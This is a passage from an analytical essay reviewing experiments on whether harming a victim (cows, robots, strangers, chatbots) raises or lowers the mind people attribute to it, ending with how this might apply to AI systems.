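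They began with surveys of attitudes. Among 187 Americans, those who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (a correlation of −0.39). Approval of killing murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much humanity people saw in them (−0.01). The researchers used "humanity" to mean capacities such as planning and feeling pain, love and anger, which is close to what other researchers call mind. They then surveyed 101 people about drone strikes. Those who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians showed more support for strikes that kill civilians (−0.34), but people's view of terrorists' humanity did not clearly predict support for strikes that kill terrorists.

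The third study tested whether dehumanizing someone makes people more willing to hurt him. The 363 participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that the stranger was a man, while others read that he was a 29-year-old named John who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure.

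When the motive was money, participants were more willing to hurt the nameless man (4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7) than John (3.90). When the motive was punishment, the description made almost no difference (4.04 and 4.13). The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the article's title suggests, because if the description mattered equally for both motives, a difference this large between them would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

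The last two experiments reverse the direction and test whether harming someone changes how much mind people attribute to him, the question on which the cow and robot findings differ. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin. Some imagined doing it for $10, and others as punishment, after imagining that the stranger was evil and enjoyed making people suffer. Comparison groups imagined the same strangers without the pinprick. The stranger was awake in the fourth experiment (352 people) and asleep in the fifth (362 people), because people attribute less mind to someone who is unconscious.

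| Stranger and motive | Humanity without harm (1 to 5) | Humanity with harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, for $10 | 4.46 | 3.91 | −0.55 |
| Awake and evil, as punishment | 3.78 | 3.98 | +0.20 |
| Asleep, for $10 | 2.85 | 2.99 | +0.14 |
| Asleep and evil, as punishment | 2.98 | 3.60 | +0.62 |

The drop for the awake stranger and the rise for the sleeping evil one are both clear, at about 0.7 standard deviations each, but the other two changes could be due to chance. The drop is several times larger than anything in the slaughter experiments, even though participants only imagined the harm, which was just a pinprick. Participants were probably not trying to please the researchers, since all had a chance to guess the hypothesis and none did.

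The fourth experiment on its own has a weakness. People already rated the evil stranger well below the ordinary one before any harm, so his rating had less room to fall, and after the pinprick the two ratings were almost equal. The fifth experiment avoids this problem because both sleeping strangers started with nearly the same rating, and only the punished one's rating rose much. The pinprick waking the sleeper and so restoring his mind can't explain this difference, because it would do that whatever the motive.

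The participants imagined doing the same thing with the same pin, but they saw less mind in a victim they would hurt for money and more in one they would punish. These results count against simply dividing people into those who do harm and those who watch. How much mind people see in a victim seems to depend on whether the harm is easier to carry out, or makes more sense, if the victim has no mind.

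These results also don't show whether doing harm or gaining from it matters more, because the participants who imagined earning $10 imagined both pricking the stranger and getting the money. Researchers could separate the two by asking some participants to imagine pricking the stranger so that someone else gets the money, and others to imagine getting the money for a pinprick that someone else gives. Meat eaters resemble the second group, and their ratings fell much less.

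### People who mistreat robots themselves

Researchers can use robots to study real mistreatment, because they can ask people to be unkind to a machine without hurting anyone. People have also slapped, kicked, pushed and insulted robots in public places without being asked. Some researchers call this bullying rather than vandalism, because the culprits seem to want a social reaction from the robot. If that is right, they resemble the tormentor more than the factory owner, since bullying is no fun unless the victim can be upset.

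Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused a humanlike robot called Robovie in a shopping mall. Most of them said that it was more like a human than a machine, and about half thought that it could perceive its surroundings, so abusing the robot had not led most of them to see it as a mere object. But the researchers interviewed the children only after the abuse, and had no earlier ratings or comparison group of children who had left the robot alone. The abuse might have raised or lowered how much mind the children attributed to the robot, or they might have abused it because it already seemed alive.

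Most experiments on the subject change how much mind a robot seems to have and then observe how people treat it. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had participants switch off an expressive robot called iCat. People hesitated longer when it had acted both intelligent and agreeable. The robot's apparent intelligence came before the harm, so the experiment tests what restrains people from harm rather than how harm changes the mind they attribute to the robot.

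Two experiments at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand had the same structure. In the first, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. Those who had been told beforehand that the robot could think and feel condemned the mistreatment somewhat more than those who had been told it couldn't. The researchers did not measure how much mind people attributed to the robot afterwards.

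In the second experiment, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot that chirps and makes facial expressions with its eyes. An introduction described Vector as either able or unable to think and feel. In a pilot study, similar introductions had produced mind ratings of 2.64 and 1.90 out of 5, respectively. All participants did things that Vector reacted to badly. They told it that it was a bad robot, held it in the air, and turned it upside down and shook it. Afterwards they chose one of four reviews to display next to Vector at a public open day. Two of the reviews were condescending about the robot.

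Participants who had read that Vector could think and feel were more opposed to mistreating it (3.98 against 3.57 on a five-point scale), but they were not clearly less likely to pick a condescending review. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also found that people who picked a condescending review were more opposed to mistreating Vector than people who didn't. Belittling a robot may appeal most to people who take it seriously. It is also possible that they didn't see the reviews as insults, since all four were positive overall.

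Surveys of how people treat robots leave the direction of causation just as uncertain. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, cites research in which people were more verbally aggressive toward robots when they attributed less mind to them. A low opinion of the robots' minds may have encouraged the abuse, or the abusers may have lowered their opinion to excuse it.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some participants harm a robot or chatbot, others treat it well, and both groups then rate its mind. The closest is the Japanese study of the housework robot, in which a repair raised the robot's ratings only if participants imagined doing it themselves. This suggests that a person's own part in an act can matter, but the study tested kindness rather than harm, and participants only read about the repair.

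In the Canterbury experiment, which was close to the missing test, everyone shook Vector but nobody rated its mind afterwards. Researchers could ask some participants to shake the robot, others to stroke it, and a third group only to watch someone else shake it. They would also need to vary the reason for shaking, for example by paying some people for each shake and telling others that Vector had cheated them in a game. If gain is what leads people to deny minds, only the paid participants should attribute less mind to Vector afterwards, and those retaliating should attribute more.

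## Whether it matters how much mind the victim seemed to have before

Cows and robots also differ in how much mind people see in them before anyone harms them. Ward, Olsen and Wegner proposed that this difference explains the conflict. On their account, harm leads people to attribute more mind to a victim who seemed to have little or none, but less to one who plainly had a mind. They offered this explanation in *The Harm-Made Mind* to reconcile their results for corpses, robots and unconscious patients with earlier research on dehumanization.

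On this account, even a bystander who has no stake in the harm, and so nothing to justify, would see less mind in a woman who has been beaten and more in a robot that has been beaten.

Dyadic completion explains why harm shouldn't raise a conscious adult's mind rating, since no victim is missing. But it predicts no change, whereas Ward and colleagues claim the rating drops. They attribute the drop to dehumanization, which they think happens to victims "only when these entities have a mind to begin with". This condition makes sense, since people can't deny a mind they never perceived. But it doesn't explain why people would want to deny a victim's mind, and someone reading a story about a stranger has no obvious motive to do so.

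### A woman abused by her boss

The evidence for the drop comes from the fifth experiment in *The Harm-Made Mind*, in which the victim was a fully conscious adult called Sharon. One group read that her boss physically abused her, and the other read that he behaved normally. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, those who read about the abuse attributed less mind to Sharon overall and thought her less able to feel pain.

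Sharon's lower rating for sensitivity to pain is harder to explain than her lower ratings for planning and self-control, which might only mean that readers thought she was too frightened to think clearly. Readers may assume that a woman whose boss hits her has got used to the pain, but they could believe that and still think she has as much of a mind as anyone. Researchers could test this explanation by telling readers that the boss had never hit her before.

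Sharon also differs from the other victims in ways unrelated to how much mind they seemed to have. She can resign, complain or hit back, which Ann, George and the corpse cannot do. Some readers may think less of her for staying in the job, much as Lerner and Simmons's students thought less of a woman they had to watch suffer, and that low opinion could affect their other ratings. Ward and colleagues varied the harm within each story, but they could change how much mind the victim had only by changing the story. A better test would keep the victim and the attack the same, and have the boss hit Sharon either at her desk or while she lies in a coma.

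The pinprick experiments by Rai, Valdesolo and Graham came close to testing this, because the stranger was awake in one and asleep in the other. Harm changed the sleeping man's mind rating more favorably than the waking man's, by about 0.7 points when people imagined hurting him for money and 0.4 when they imagined punishing him. That favors the prior-mind account, although the comparison is between two separate experiments. But the waking man was rated as having a good deal of mind to begin with, so on that account imagining punishing him should have lowered his rating, and it didn't. The victim's prior mind and the reason for hurting him both seem to matter.

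### Injured human and robotic faces

Küster and Swiderska tested the account with pictures. They put the burn that raised the robotic face's rating on a human face too, and built both faces on the same skin textures so that their neutral expressions would match. Based on Sharon's case, they predicted that harm would raise the robot's rating and lower the human's.

| What the hand held | Human face, no burn | Human face, burn | Change for human face | Change for robotic face |
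|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taser | 4.19 | 4.42 | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Flower | 4.05 | 5.37 | +1.32 | +0.16 |

Instead, the burn raised the human face's rating by 0.78 points and the robotic face's by 0.22, averaged over the taser and the flower. A gap this large would arise by chance about 14 times in 100, so it is unclear whether the human face really gained more. But the result doesn't support the idea that an injury reduces the mind people attribute to a victim who looks human.

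Nearly all of that rise comes from the flower pictures, though, and Sharon's case is more like the taser pictures. About 32 people saw each picture, which is too few to measure a small change. The result for the human face with the taser is compatible with anything from a drop of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.1. The large rise with the flower may also have a separate cause, since a hand offering a flower to someone with a burned face looks like an attempt to comfort her, and people may naturally attribute feelings to someone being comforted.

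A defender of the account could also object that the human face didn't seem to have a full mind. It was computer-generated, and without the burn it averaged only about 4.1 out of 7. Küster and Swiderska acknowledge that some viewers may have taken it for another artificial character that looked more human. If so, its mind was in doubt, and the account predicts that harm would raise the mind people attributed to it.

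This defense makes another result harder to explain. The grazing animal in the slaughter experiment by Bastian and colleagues started with a score close to that of the unburned human face, but the animal's rating fell with harm while the face's rose. The two questionnaires covered different capacities, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, if harm can either raise or lower the ratings of victims in the middle of the scale, something other than their starting score must determine which happens.

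The account also doesn't specify how much mind a victim must seem to have for harm to lower the mind people attribute to it. Ward's examples make this harder to determine. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Ward also applies the findings to gorillas and lab rats, and thinks people attribute more mind to these animals when they think of them in moral terms. Most people would call a gorilla conscious, so by the account's logic, harming one should lower the mind people attribute to it.

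*Avatars in Pain* (Swiderska and Küster, 2018) reports an earlier experiment with results similar to those for the burned faces. Participants saw robotic and humanlike faces with or without a wound. They attributed more mind to the wounded faces of both kinds, regardless of how much mind they attributed to the unwounded ones. Unlike the later experiment, this one measured agency as well as experience. Higher ratings of pain statistically accounted for the rise in attributed experience, and pain and empathy together accounted for the rise in attributed agency.

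Neither experiment showed anyone inflicting the injury. That may be why the results differ from Sharon's, since a wound draws attention to a body that can hurt, while a story about an abusive boss draws attention to how little he respects her. Another of Küster and Swiderska's measures suggests that injury and disrespect affect judgments separately. Its five items covered dehumanization, such as treating the victim as an object or a means to an end. Scores were more than a point higher with the taser than with the flower for both faces, and the burn made no clear difference. Mind ratings, by contrast, rose with the burn and hardly changed with the object in the hand.

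Küster and Swiderska take the dehumanization scores as evidence that hostile treatment dehumanizes its victims. But a participant who sees a hand pointing a taser at a face may agree that the face is being treated as an object because that describes the action, even if she doesn't think of the face as an object herself.

### Whether the limits of the scale create the pattern

Sharon's rating starts near the top of the scale and can hardly rise, just as a corpse's rating, near the bottom, has little room to fall. Küster and Swiderska suggest that such floor and ceiling effects may have influenced the results of *The Harm-Made Mind*.

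The limits of the rating scale can shrink a change that is the same for everyone, but they can't reverse it. Suppose that 80 of 100 readers give Sharon a 7, the highest rating, and the other 20 give her a 6, for an average of 6.8. If harm made every reader want to add a point, the 20 would move up to 7 and the 80 would stay at 7, so the average would rise by only 0.2, to 7.0.

The outcome is different if readers disagree. Suppose harm makes half of each group want to add a point and the other half want to take one away. Among the 80 who started at 7, 40 want to go up but can't, and the other 40 drop to 6. The average falls to 6.4, even though as many readers wanted to raise their rating as lower it. The table gives the same invented calculation for victims who start near the bottom (80 ratings of 1 and 20 of 2) and in the middle (80 of 4 and 20 of 5).

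| Where the victim starts | Average before harm | Everyone adds a point | Everyone takes a point away | Half add, half take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| In the middle | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Near the top | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

In the last column, the corpse seems to gain a mind and Sharon seems to lose part of hers, although readers responded to both in the same way. Careless answers tend to raise a corpse's average and would tend to lower Sharon's. So the scale could produce the whole pattern in *The Harm-Made Mind* if readers are divided or if the stories of harm distract them.

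Other evidence suggests that the victim's starting rating doesn't explain everything. The human face in Küster and Swiderska's pictures started in the middle of the scale, with room to move either way, and the burn raised its rating. The cows and sheep also started near the middle, in the original slaughter experiment and the replication by Jacobs and colleagues, but their ratings fell. In the experiments by Wieringa and colleagues, the stabbing raised the emotional George's pain rating by at least as much as the unemotional George's, although the emotional George started higher and had more room to fall. If the ratings rose because they started near the bottom of the scale, the emotional George's should have risen less.

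The drop in Sharon's rating is the result most open to doubt on these grounds, because no similar case in the middle of the scale supports it. Researchers could remove the ceiling by asking people to compare Sharon with an average woman, on a scale from "feels much less pain" to "feels much more pain". An unharmed Sharon should then score near the midpoint, and harm could move her rating in either direction.

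An experiment that asks people to rate a victim's mind before and after they learn of the harm needs a comparison group who rate the victim twice without reading about any harm. If the prior-mind account is right, people who gave high ratings at first should lower them after learning of the harm, and people who gave low ratings should raise them. But the same pattern would appear even if harm had no effect. Some of the highest first ratings are high by chance, because a participant misread a question or was in a generous mood, and her second rating will tend to be closer to the average. The lowest ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. Only a difference between the two groups would count as evidence.

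### Animals and the people who see most mind in them

Animals allow a different test because people disagree widely about their minds. If harm lowers ratings of mind more for victims who seem to have more of it, the people who see the most mind in a cow should lower their ratings most when they read about its slaughter. Vegetarians credited the animals with more mind than meat eaters did, yet mention of slaughter did not lower their ratings. The students waiting for roast meat and those waiting for apples started with nearly the same view of the animals' minds, but only those expecting meat lowered it by much. How much mind the animals seemed to have beforehand can't explain either difference.

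A weaker version of the account could still be true, in which people deny a mind only if they perceive one and have a reason to deny it. Meat eaters meet both conditions when they are about to eat beef. Vegetarians see a mind in the cow but have no reason to deny it, and readers of the George stories see little mind to deny and have no stake in the stabbing. This version fits the animal experiments well, but it doesn't fit Sharon. Her readers had no stake in the abuse, so they should not have changed her rating. They might have wanted to believe that the world is just, as Lerner's theory suggests, but then nearly anyone who reads about an innocent victim has a reason to deny her a mind, and the second condition excludes almost no one.

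Researchers also can't easily know what people thought of an animal before the harm. If years of eating meat have already lowered people's opinion of cows, as Bastian and colleagues suggest, then the starting rating partly reflects the motive that researchers want to separate from it. An unfamiliar species would work better. Researchers could tell some participants that the animal has a rich mental life and others that it has a simple one, and then tell half of each group that they are about to taste its meat.

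### Where AI systems fall on the scale

Most people put AI systems near the bottom of the scale for feeling. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. By "subjective experience" they meant having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things, for example, or feels pleasure and pain. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with such experience would exist by certain dates, and the others gave the year by which that probability would reach certain levels.

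| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (May 2024) | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Respondents disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. The average probability for 2024 was 16% among the public and 12% among researchers, well above the medians, because a minority gave much higher answers. The median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25% among the public and 10% among researchers.

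These answers describe AI systems before anyone harms them, but they aren't the same as the mind ratings used in the experiments. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI feels anything would probably mark "strongly disagree" when asked whether a particular chatbot can feel pain, and someone who sees a 20% chance might too. The survey is also from May 2024, and people may answer differently about the more capable systems they use now. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books as well as people do. No more than half of the researchers thought so for any task in the survey. Members of the public who held this view and come to believe that AI can do such work will have to either attribute experience to it or stop believing that the work requires experience.

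The prior-mind account predicts that people who see almost no chance that AI feels anything will attribute more mind to an AI system after someone harms it, because they are in roughly the same position as readers who doubt that George can feel pain. It predicts that people who already believe AI is conscious will attribute less mind to the system after the harm.

The survey asked only about experience, and machines usually score higher for agency, the capacity to think and act. In Wieringa and colleagues' pretest, even the unemotional George, who scored very low for the capacity to feel, averaged 3.9 out of 7 for agency. The account doesn't specify how harm should affect a victim with such different scores. Perhaps harm raises ratings of the capacities people doubt and lowers ratings of those they accept. The emotional George loosely fits this idea. His pain rating rose after the stabbing,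 while his agency rating fell from 4.37 to 4.13 in the first experiment and from 4.20 to 4.00 in the second. If the stabbing had no effect on agency, the two experiments together would show a drop that large about one time in 20. But the unemotional George also started near the middle of the agency scale, and his agency ratings rose slightly in both experiments.

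## Which effect would prevail toward AI

A person who uses an AI system gains from it, as the meat eater gains from slaughter, which suggests that she will deny the system a mind if she learns that her use harms it. But she probably starts out thinking that it feels little or nothing, as most readers of the George stories thought of George, which suggests that she will attribute more mind to it if she sees someone abuse it. It is also possible that neither learning of the harm nor seeing the abuse would change her view much.

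### Profit and habit

People seem to deny mind only when they benefit from a harmful practice and don't intend to give it up. The use of AI could come to fit that description well. Companies sell it, office workers save hours with it, and most people see nothing wrong with giving a chatbot routine work. If evidence emerged that such work made the system suffer, its users would face something like the meat paradox. They could easily resolve it by doubting the evidence, because nobody knows what an AI system can feel. As long as people see nothing wrong with ordinary use, dyadic completion doesn't lead them to infer a victim either.

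Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, lists what people could lose by accepting that AI systems are sentient, meaning capable of good or bad experiences. Products might cost more if companies had to treat the systems well. Regulators might limit the use of AI in medicine and education, AI systems might earn wages or own companies, and humans might feel less special. Caviola suggests that these losses could lead people to dismiss AI sentience, knowingly or not, as people have denied minds to the animals they eat. Companies might also keep changing their definition of sentience so that their own products never meet it.

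Caviola also compares AI systems to pets and farmed animals. People may worry about the well-being of a companion chatbot but ignore the "background AIs" that work out of sight, much as they look after dogs and overlook factory-farmed pigs. The comparison is about concern, but it could extend to perceived minds, since meat eaters also attribute more mind to pets than to animals that people eat.

All this is a forecast, and Caviola considers lasting skepticism about AI sentience only one of three plausible outcomes, along with gradual acceptance and a long period of disagreement. The commercial incentives don't all favor denial either. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that the owners of Replika, a companion chatbot, market it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, while one of their help pages says that it isn't sentient.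 Unlike a beef producer, a company that sells companionship gains when customers see a mind in its product, at least until they demand better treatment for it.

### Robots in a radioactive mine

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people deny mental abilities to robots that do deadly work. They asked participants to imagine a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human, and showed them a video of a realistic avatar introducing itself as one. One group learned nothing more. A second group read that the robots' parts wear out until the robots die. A third read that people send the robots to work in radioactive mines, where the radiation damages them and they die early.

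The 519 participants in the final sample then rated the robot's ability to comprehend harm, such as understanding when someone is harming it and contemplating its own existence. They also rated their moral concern, such as how wrong it would be to harm the robot or let it die when this was avoidable.

| What participants read | Ability to comprehend harm (0 to 100) | Moral concern (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
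| Nothing more | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| The robots wear out and die | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| The robots die from work in the mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

The mining robots' rating for comprehending harm was 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations lower than the other two groups' ratings. The drop in the newer slaughter experiments was smaller, at about 0.15. A natural death had no effect in the second group, so the word "death" did not cause the lower rating.

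De Freitas and colleagues attribute the drop to cognitive dissonance from exploiting the robots, but they didn't test this explanation. They didn't measure discomfort or check whether a lower rating relieved it. They also didn't compare people who stood to gain from the mining with people who did not, the comparison that made the roast meat experiment persuasive. No participant owned a mine or was about to use a robot. Everybody arguably gains a little when robots do work that would kill people, but all the participants shared that stake, so the experiment can't show how it affected their ratings.

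The mining robots also had a job, while the robots in the other two groups had none. Participants may have thought that an engineer who builds a machine for a deadly mine wouldn't give it an understanding of its own death, or that people wouldn't put robots with that understanding in such a mine. Both are ordinary inferences from how people use a thing, and participants could make them without feeling guilty. The story described the robots as mentally indistinguishable from humans, which should have ruled out such guesses. But participants evidently didn't fully accept this, because even the unharmed robots scored below the midpoint of the scale.

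Measured in standard deviations, moral concern fell about twice as far as the mind rating. De Freitas and colleagues estimate that the lower mind rating accounted for 4 to 5 of the 14 to 16 points that concern fell. So the mining story seems to have reduced concern mostly in other ways. As in the experiment with dried beef, people may also have lowered their concern first and their view of the mind afterwards.

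This may not contradict the George experiments, where harm raised a robot's pain rating, because both the stories and the questions differ. Dyadic completion would predict that the difference in stories matters. Readers condemn Dr. Richardson, but the mining story has no villain, only a dangerous job that somebody has to do, so readers may not have seen a wrong that needed a victim. As for the questions, a person could think that a robot feels pain and still doubt that it grasps the "existential significance of wear and tear", as one of the statements puts it.

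### Robots built for profit and robots built for company

The mind people attribute to a robot also depends on the robot's purpose, whether or not anyone harms it. In the first of several experiments in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) asked 151 people in London to read descriptions of four robots. Some participants read that the robots had economic jobs, such as guiding customers around a shop. Others read that they had social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company, and a third group read nothing about a job. Participants rated the robots' capacity for emotion on a scale from 0 to 100. The social robots averaged 25.9 and the economic robots 13.5. Ratings of the capacity to think hardly differed.

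People saw more feeling in the social robots than in the economic ones because a social job raised the rating. The robots with no stated job scored 11.6, about the same as the economic robots. If people had denied emotion to the economic robots because they profit from them, as motivated denial would predict, those robots should have scored lower than the ones with no job. Wang and Krumhuber's explanation is that keeping someone company involves sharing feelings, so people assume that a robot built to do it has feelings.

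A later experiment with 172 people varied how much money or companionship each robot would provide. Robots expected to make large profits for companies averaged 24.1 for emotion, compared with 23.0 for those expected to make little. Robots expected to provide a lot of companionship averaged 36.9, compared with 26.9 for those expected to provide little. Higher expected profit therefore did not lower perceived emotion. Low expected profit did lower the rating for thinking, presumably because a robot that earns little seems less clever.

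So people could see more mind in a companion chatbot than in an agent that processes invoices, even if they had nothing to justify. Caviola's comparison with pets and farmed animals would then hold for AI, but for a different reason. But Wang and Krumhuber's results don't rule out that people deny mind to robots when they themselves profit, because the profits in their descriptions went to "the corporate world" and nobody harmed the robots. People may also have thought of robots as tools for so long that any denial of mind already affects how they see a robot without a stated job, as Bastian and colleagues suggest of meat eaters and cows.

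Wang and Krumhuber's last experiment suggests that people protect useful machines without seeing much of a mind in them. They asked 110 participants to imagine that four robots were about to receive an electric shock and that they could save three. Participants were least willing to sacrifice the robot that provided a lot of companionship, which they also thought was the most capable of pain and sadness. But they were much less willing to sacrifice a highly profitable robot (3.60 on a scale up to 7) than an unprofitable one (5.45), although they attributed no more feeling to it. Careful treatment of an AI system is therefore weak evidence that its users think it can suffer.

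### The case that people will see more mind in AI

The harm-made mind effect appears with victims whose minds are in doubt, as the minds of AI systems are for most people. AI systems also differ from the robot in the George stories in two ways that favor the effect. They can answer an insult in words, whereas readers had to imagine George's side. Anyone can also share a screenshot or video of the abuse, so a single incident can reach millions of people who had no part in it and don't gain from it.

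People do react to such incidents. Caviola mentions viewers who were concerned by videos of people hitting Boston Dynamics robots, soldiers who held funerals for military robots, and Replika users who were distressed when the company removed the chatbot's erotic features. Some of these users compared their relationship with the chatbot to a human romance. But "clankers" has also gone viral as a slur for robots and AI systems, as Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

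None of these reactions measures mind attribution. The Replika users had lost something they valued, and people can also grieve when a television series ends. Someone who calls a delivery robot a clanker may be joking about a machine, or annoyed enough to treat it like a person. Caviola leaves open whether an emotional bond with an AI system leads people to think it is sentient, and suggests that a good test would be whether they give up something of their own to relieve its apparent pain.

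Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured the reaction to losing an AI system more carefully. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to versions the researchers had adjusted to be warm and relationship-seeking, and others to colder ones. Participants with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness, out of 100, when conversations ended. Sadness grew in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. But participants were sad about their own loss, and a person can miss a chatbot without thinking that it minds the separation.

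Lucius Caviola describes an experiment he and Carter Allen ran that addresses the question more directly. Participants played a game with GPT-4, which had been instructed to act as if it were sentient. In each round, participants could earn more money by "harming" the AI. If they did, it described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. If they didn't, it thanked them. Participants rated its capacity to suffer before and after the game, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the same as humans).

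The average mind rating rose from 9.5 to 15.1. Participants had earned money by harming the AI in an average of about 1.8 of the three rounds, so a strong tendency to deny minds for gain should have lowered the ratings. But the ratings were already too low to fall far, and the AI's pleading gave participants a reason to raise them that was unrelated to anyone's wrongdoing. Its gratitude may have done the same for people who spared it. Participants also chose whether to harm the AI, so even if those who harmed it had given it lower ratings at the end than those who did not, this could have been because people who see less mind in an AI are more willing to harm it.

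A rise of 5.6 points is also small for an AI that described its pain in detail. Caviola reports that participants tended to see the display as pretense. This problem doesn't arise with Ann, the corpse or the cow. People know that companies train chatbots to imitate human conversation, so they can explain away a plea for mercy as more imitation.

### The case that neither effect matters much

A user who is sure that chatbots feel nothing can use one for twelve hours a day, or swear at it, without the clash of beliefs that troubles a meat eater. She has no discomfort to reduce, so she has no motive to change her view of the chatbot. She may deny that it has a mind, but not because of how she treats it.

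Public opinion seems to be close to that position. Ali Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who is warm and friendly and seems completely human. Emma turns out to be an AI system, and experts unanimously agree that Emma has real feelings. Yet 70% of participants attributed more feeling to an ant than to Emma. The ratings rose only slightly when participants imagined knowing Emma for a year, or when Emma had a lifelike body or was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Since a year of friendship and the agreement of all experts had so little effect, one video of a man shouting at a chatbot is unlikely to change people's minds much.

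But people are bad at predicting how they would react to things they haven't experienced, as Caviola points out, and their abstract views about AI minds can change easily. De Freitas and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then asked them to write down why the argument was likely to be true. On a ten-point scale of belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds, the first group ended up at 6.36 and the second at 3.02. The question was about what robots might become, and people may accept that robots could one day have minds more readily than they accept that a machine in front of them has feelings.

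Even someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that her chatbot suffers may feel uneasy about insulting it, and it is unclear from dissonance theory how strong a belief has to be to cause conflict. Peters adds that a user might sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it, and points out that researchers studying AI consciousness have asked people only for their stated views. If such guilt is common, there may be more conflict than the surveys indicate.

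Its effect would be hard to detect, though. This user already says that the chatbot has no mind, so she can't lower her rating, only become more certain of it or repeat it to herself more often. Her guilt may also have little to do with the chatbot's feelings. In the game with GPT-4, many participants who avoided harming the AI said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character, although they thought it could hardly suffer. If she is ashamed of having behaved like a bully, deciding that the chatbot felt nothing may not help much.

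These arguments apply to what people believe about AI now. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 people and found that describing an AI system as sentient raised the mind that people perceived in it and their moral consideration for AI. If more people come to think of AI as sentient, more of them will have a belief that can conflict with their use of it, which would give them a reason to deny that it has a mind. The spread of belief in AI minds may therefore be a condition for denial, and denial could become stronger while average ratings of AI minds rise.

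### Whether heavy users see less mind

Heavier users of AI seem to attribute more mind to it, although the opposite might be expected if people deny minds to things they profit from using. In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used tools like ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. The headline overstates the result. About two thirds of participants chose a number above the lowest one, but the median was only 16, according to Caviola.

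Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, repeated the question a year later with 410 people. The median rating was 6, and 43% gave the lowest possible rating. Ratings did not clearly differ with how often people used chatbots. Daily users' ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points lower to 10 points higher than those of people who had never used one, so the survey does not rule out a small amount of denial.

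More frequent use of companion services such as Replika and Character.AI, however, was associated with higher ratings for ChatGPT. Ratings were 4.5 points higher for each step on an eight-step frequency scale, a difference of about 27 points between daily users and people who had never tried a companion service. *Digital Companionship* (2025) similarly reports that 27.7% of Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users.

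This is the reverse of the pattern for meat, where the people who see the most mind in animals eat the least meat. The difference makes sense, because a chatbot is a better companion if it seems to understand, while an animal's mind doesn't improve its meat. People who readily see minds in machines therefore have a reason to seek out companion chatbots and perhaps to stay with them. The correlation would then exist even if using a chatbot didn't change anyone's beliefs.

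It could also hide an effect in either direction. Perhaps regular conversation persuades people that an AI has a mind. Perhaps using AI for gain lowers the mind people see in it, but the people who use it most started with such a high opinion of its mind that they still give higher ratings than others. Lonely people may both use AI companions more and look harder for signs of a mind. And people who come to worry about a chatbot's feelings may stop using it, as some meat eaters become vegetarians, so the remaining regular users would be those who worry less.

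Experiments that control people's exposure to AI avoid the problem that people who already attribute a mind to it may choose to use it more. Colombatto and colleagues cite one in which seeing as few as three answers from ChatGPT led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversations with AI shifted people's beliefs about AI consciousness in general, so regular use can change such beliefs.

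The survey by Colombatto and colleagues also included a small experiment of this kind. Participants answered 40 questions about the populations of countries using advice they believed came from ChatGPT, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do this before or after rating ChatGPT's mind. Those who had already used the advice rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 24.2, compared with 18.7 for those who had not. The evidence for a difference is weak, but there is no sign that briefly using ChatGPT as a tool makes people see less mind in it.

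However, these studies tested the effect of using AI, and mind denial is supposed to be a response to harm. Participants had no reason to think that asking ChatGPT about the population of Colombia would hurt it. Similarly, a meat eater who had never heard of slaughter wouldn't need to deny that animals have minds. The findings show that benefiting from AI isn't enough to lower the mind people attribute to it, but they don't show what would happen if people believed that the benefit came from harming the AI.

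### Three ordinary cases

Which effect prevails seems to depend on who does the harm, who benefits, whether anyone sees the harm as wrong, and what people believed about the victim beforehand. The table applies these conditions to three people. Its predictions are inferences from the experiments on animals, humans and robots, and researchers have not tested them on these cases.

| Case | Who does the harm, if there is any | Who gains | Is wrongdoing seen? | Predicted change in perceived mind (inference) |
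|---|---|---|---|---|
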